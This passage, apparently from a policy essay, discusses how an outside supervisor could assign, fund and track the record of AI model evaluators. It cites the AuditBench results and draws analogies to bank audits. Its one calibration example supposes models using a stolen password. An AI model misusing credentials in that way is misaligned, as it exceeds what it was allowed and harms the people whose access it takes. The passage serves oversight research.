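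| Supervisor publishes track records | Weaker, if bad records cost evaluators work | Good, after some years | Slow, and distorted by differences in access |

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an outside body assign and pay AI evaluators, much as in the Gujarat experiment. Evaluators would submit plans, and a committee would judge the quality of the plans before comparing prices. Wrenfield could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but couldn't choose the replacement. The committee would still have to know which evaluators were competent, so assignment needs some form of accreditation.

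A common fund is unreliable if its contributors can stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded by an independent trust, but the trust depends on Meta for more money. A compulsory fee would avoid this problem. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, not for reaching a favourable verdict or finding more faults. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would be hard to copy because nobody has a complete list of a model's faults.

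Using several evaluators at once is much easier for AI than for banks, because Wrenfield can give three evaluators identical copies of its model. If each had a 60% chance of finding a given fault, independently of the others, at least one would find it 94% of the time. But evaluators who use similar tools will miss similar things. With the hardest models in *AuditBench*, no added tool raised the investigator's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The supervisor should therefore choose evaluators who work in different ways.

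A supervisor can also learn about evaluators' skill by comparing their results. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion. Auditors who agree can still be wrong, but if one evaluator often finds serious faults that others then confirm, the supervisor has good reason to hire it again.

The supervisor would build each evaluator's track record by comparing its conclusions with what the models later did. It should record how much access each evaluator had, because those with the least access would otherwise look the least competent. It should also ask for probabilities, as Taylor and colleagues did, because a vague conclusion can't be shown to be wrong. If an evaluator gave each of 20 models a 5% chance of using a stolen password within a year, about one of them should do so. If six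 did, the supervisor would have good reason to doubt the evaluator's next report.
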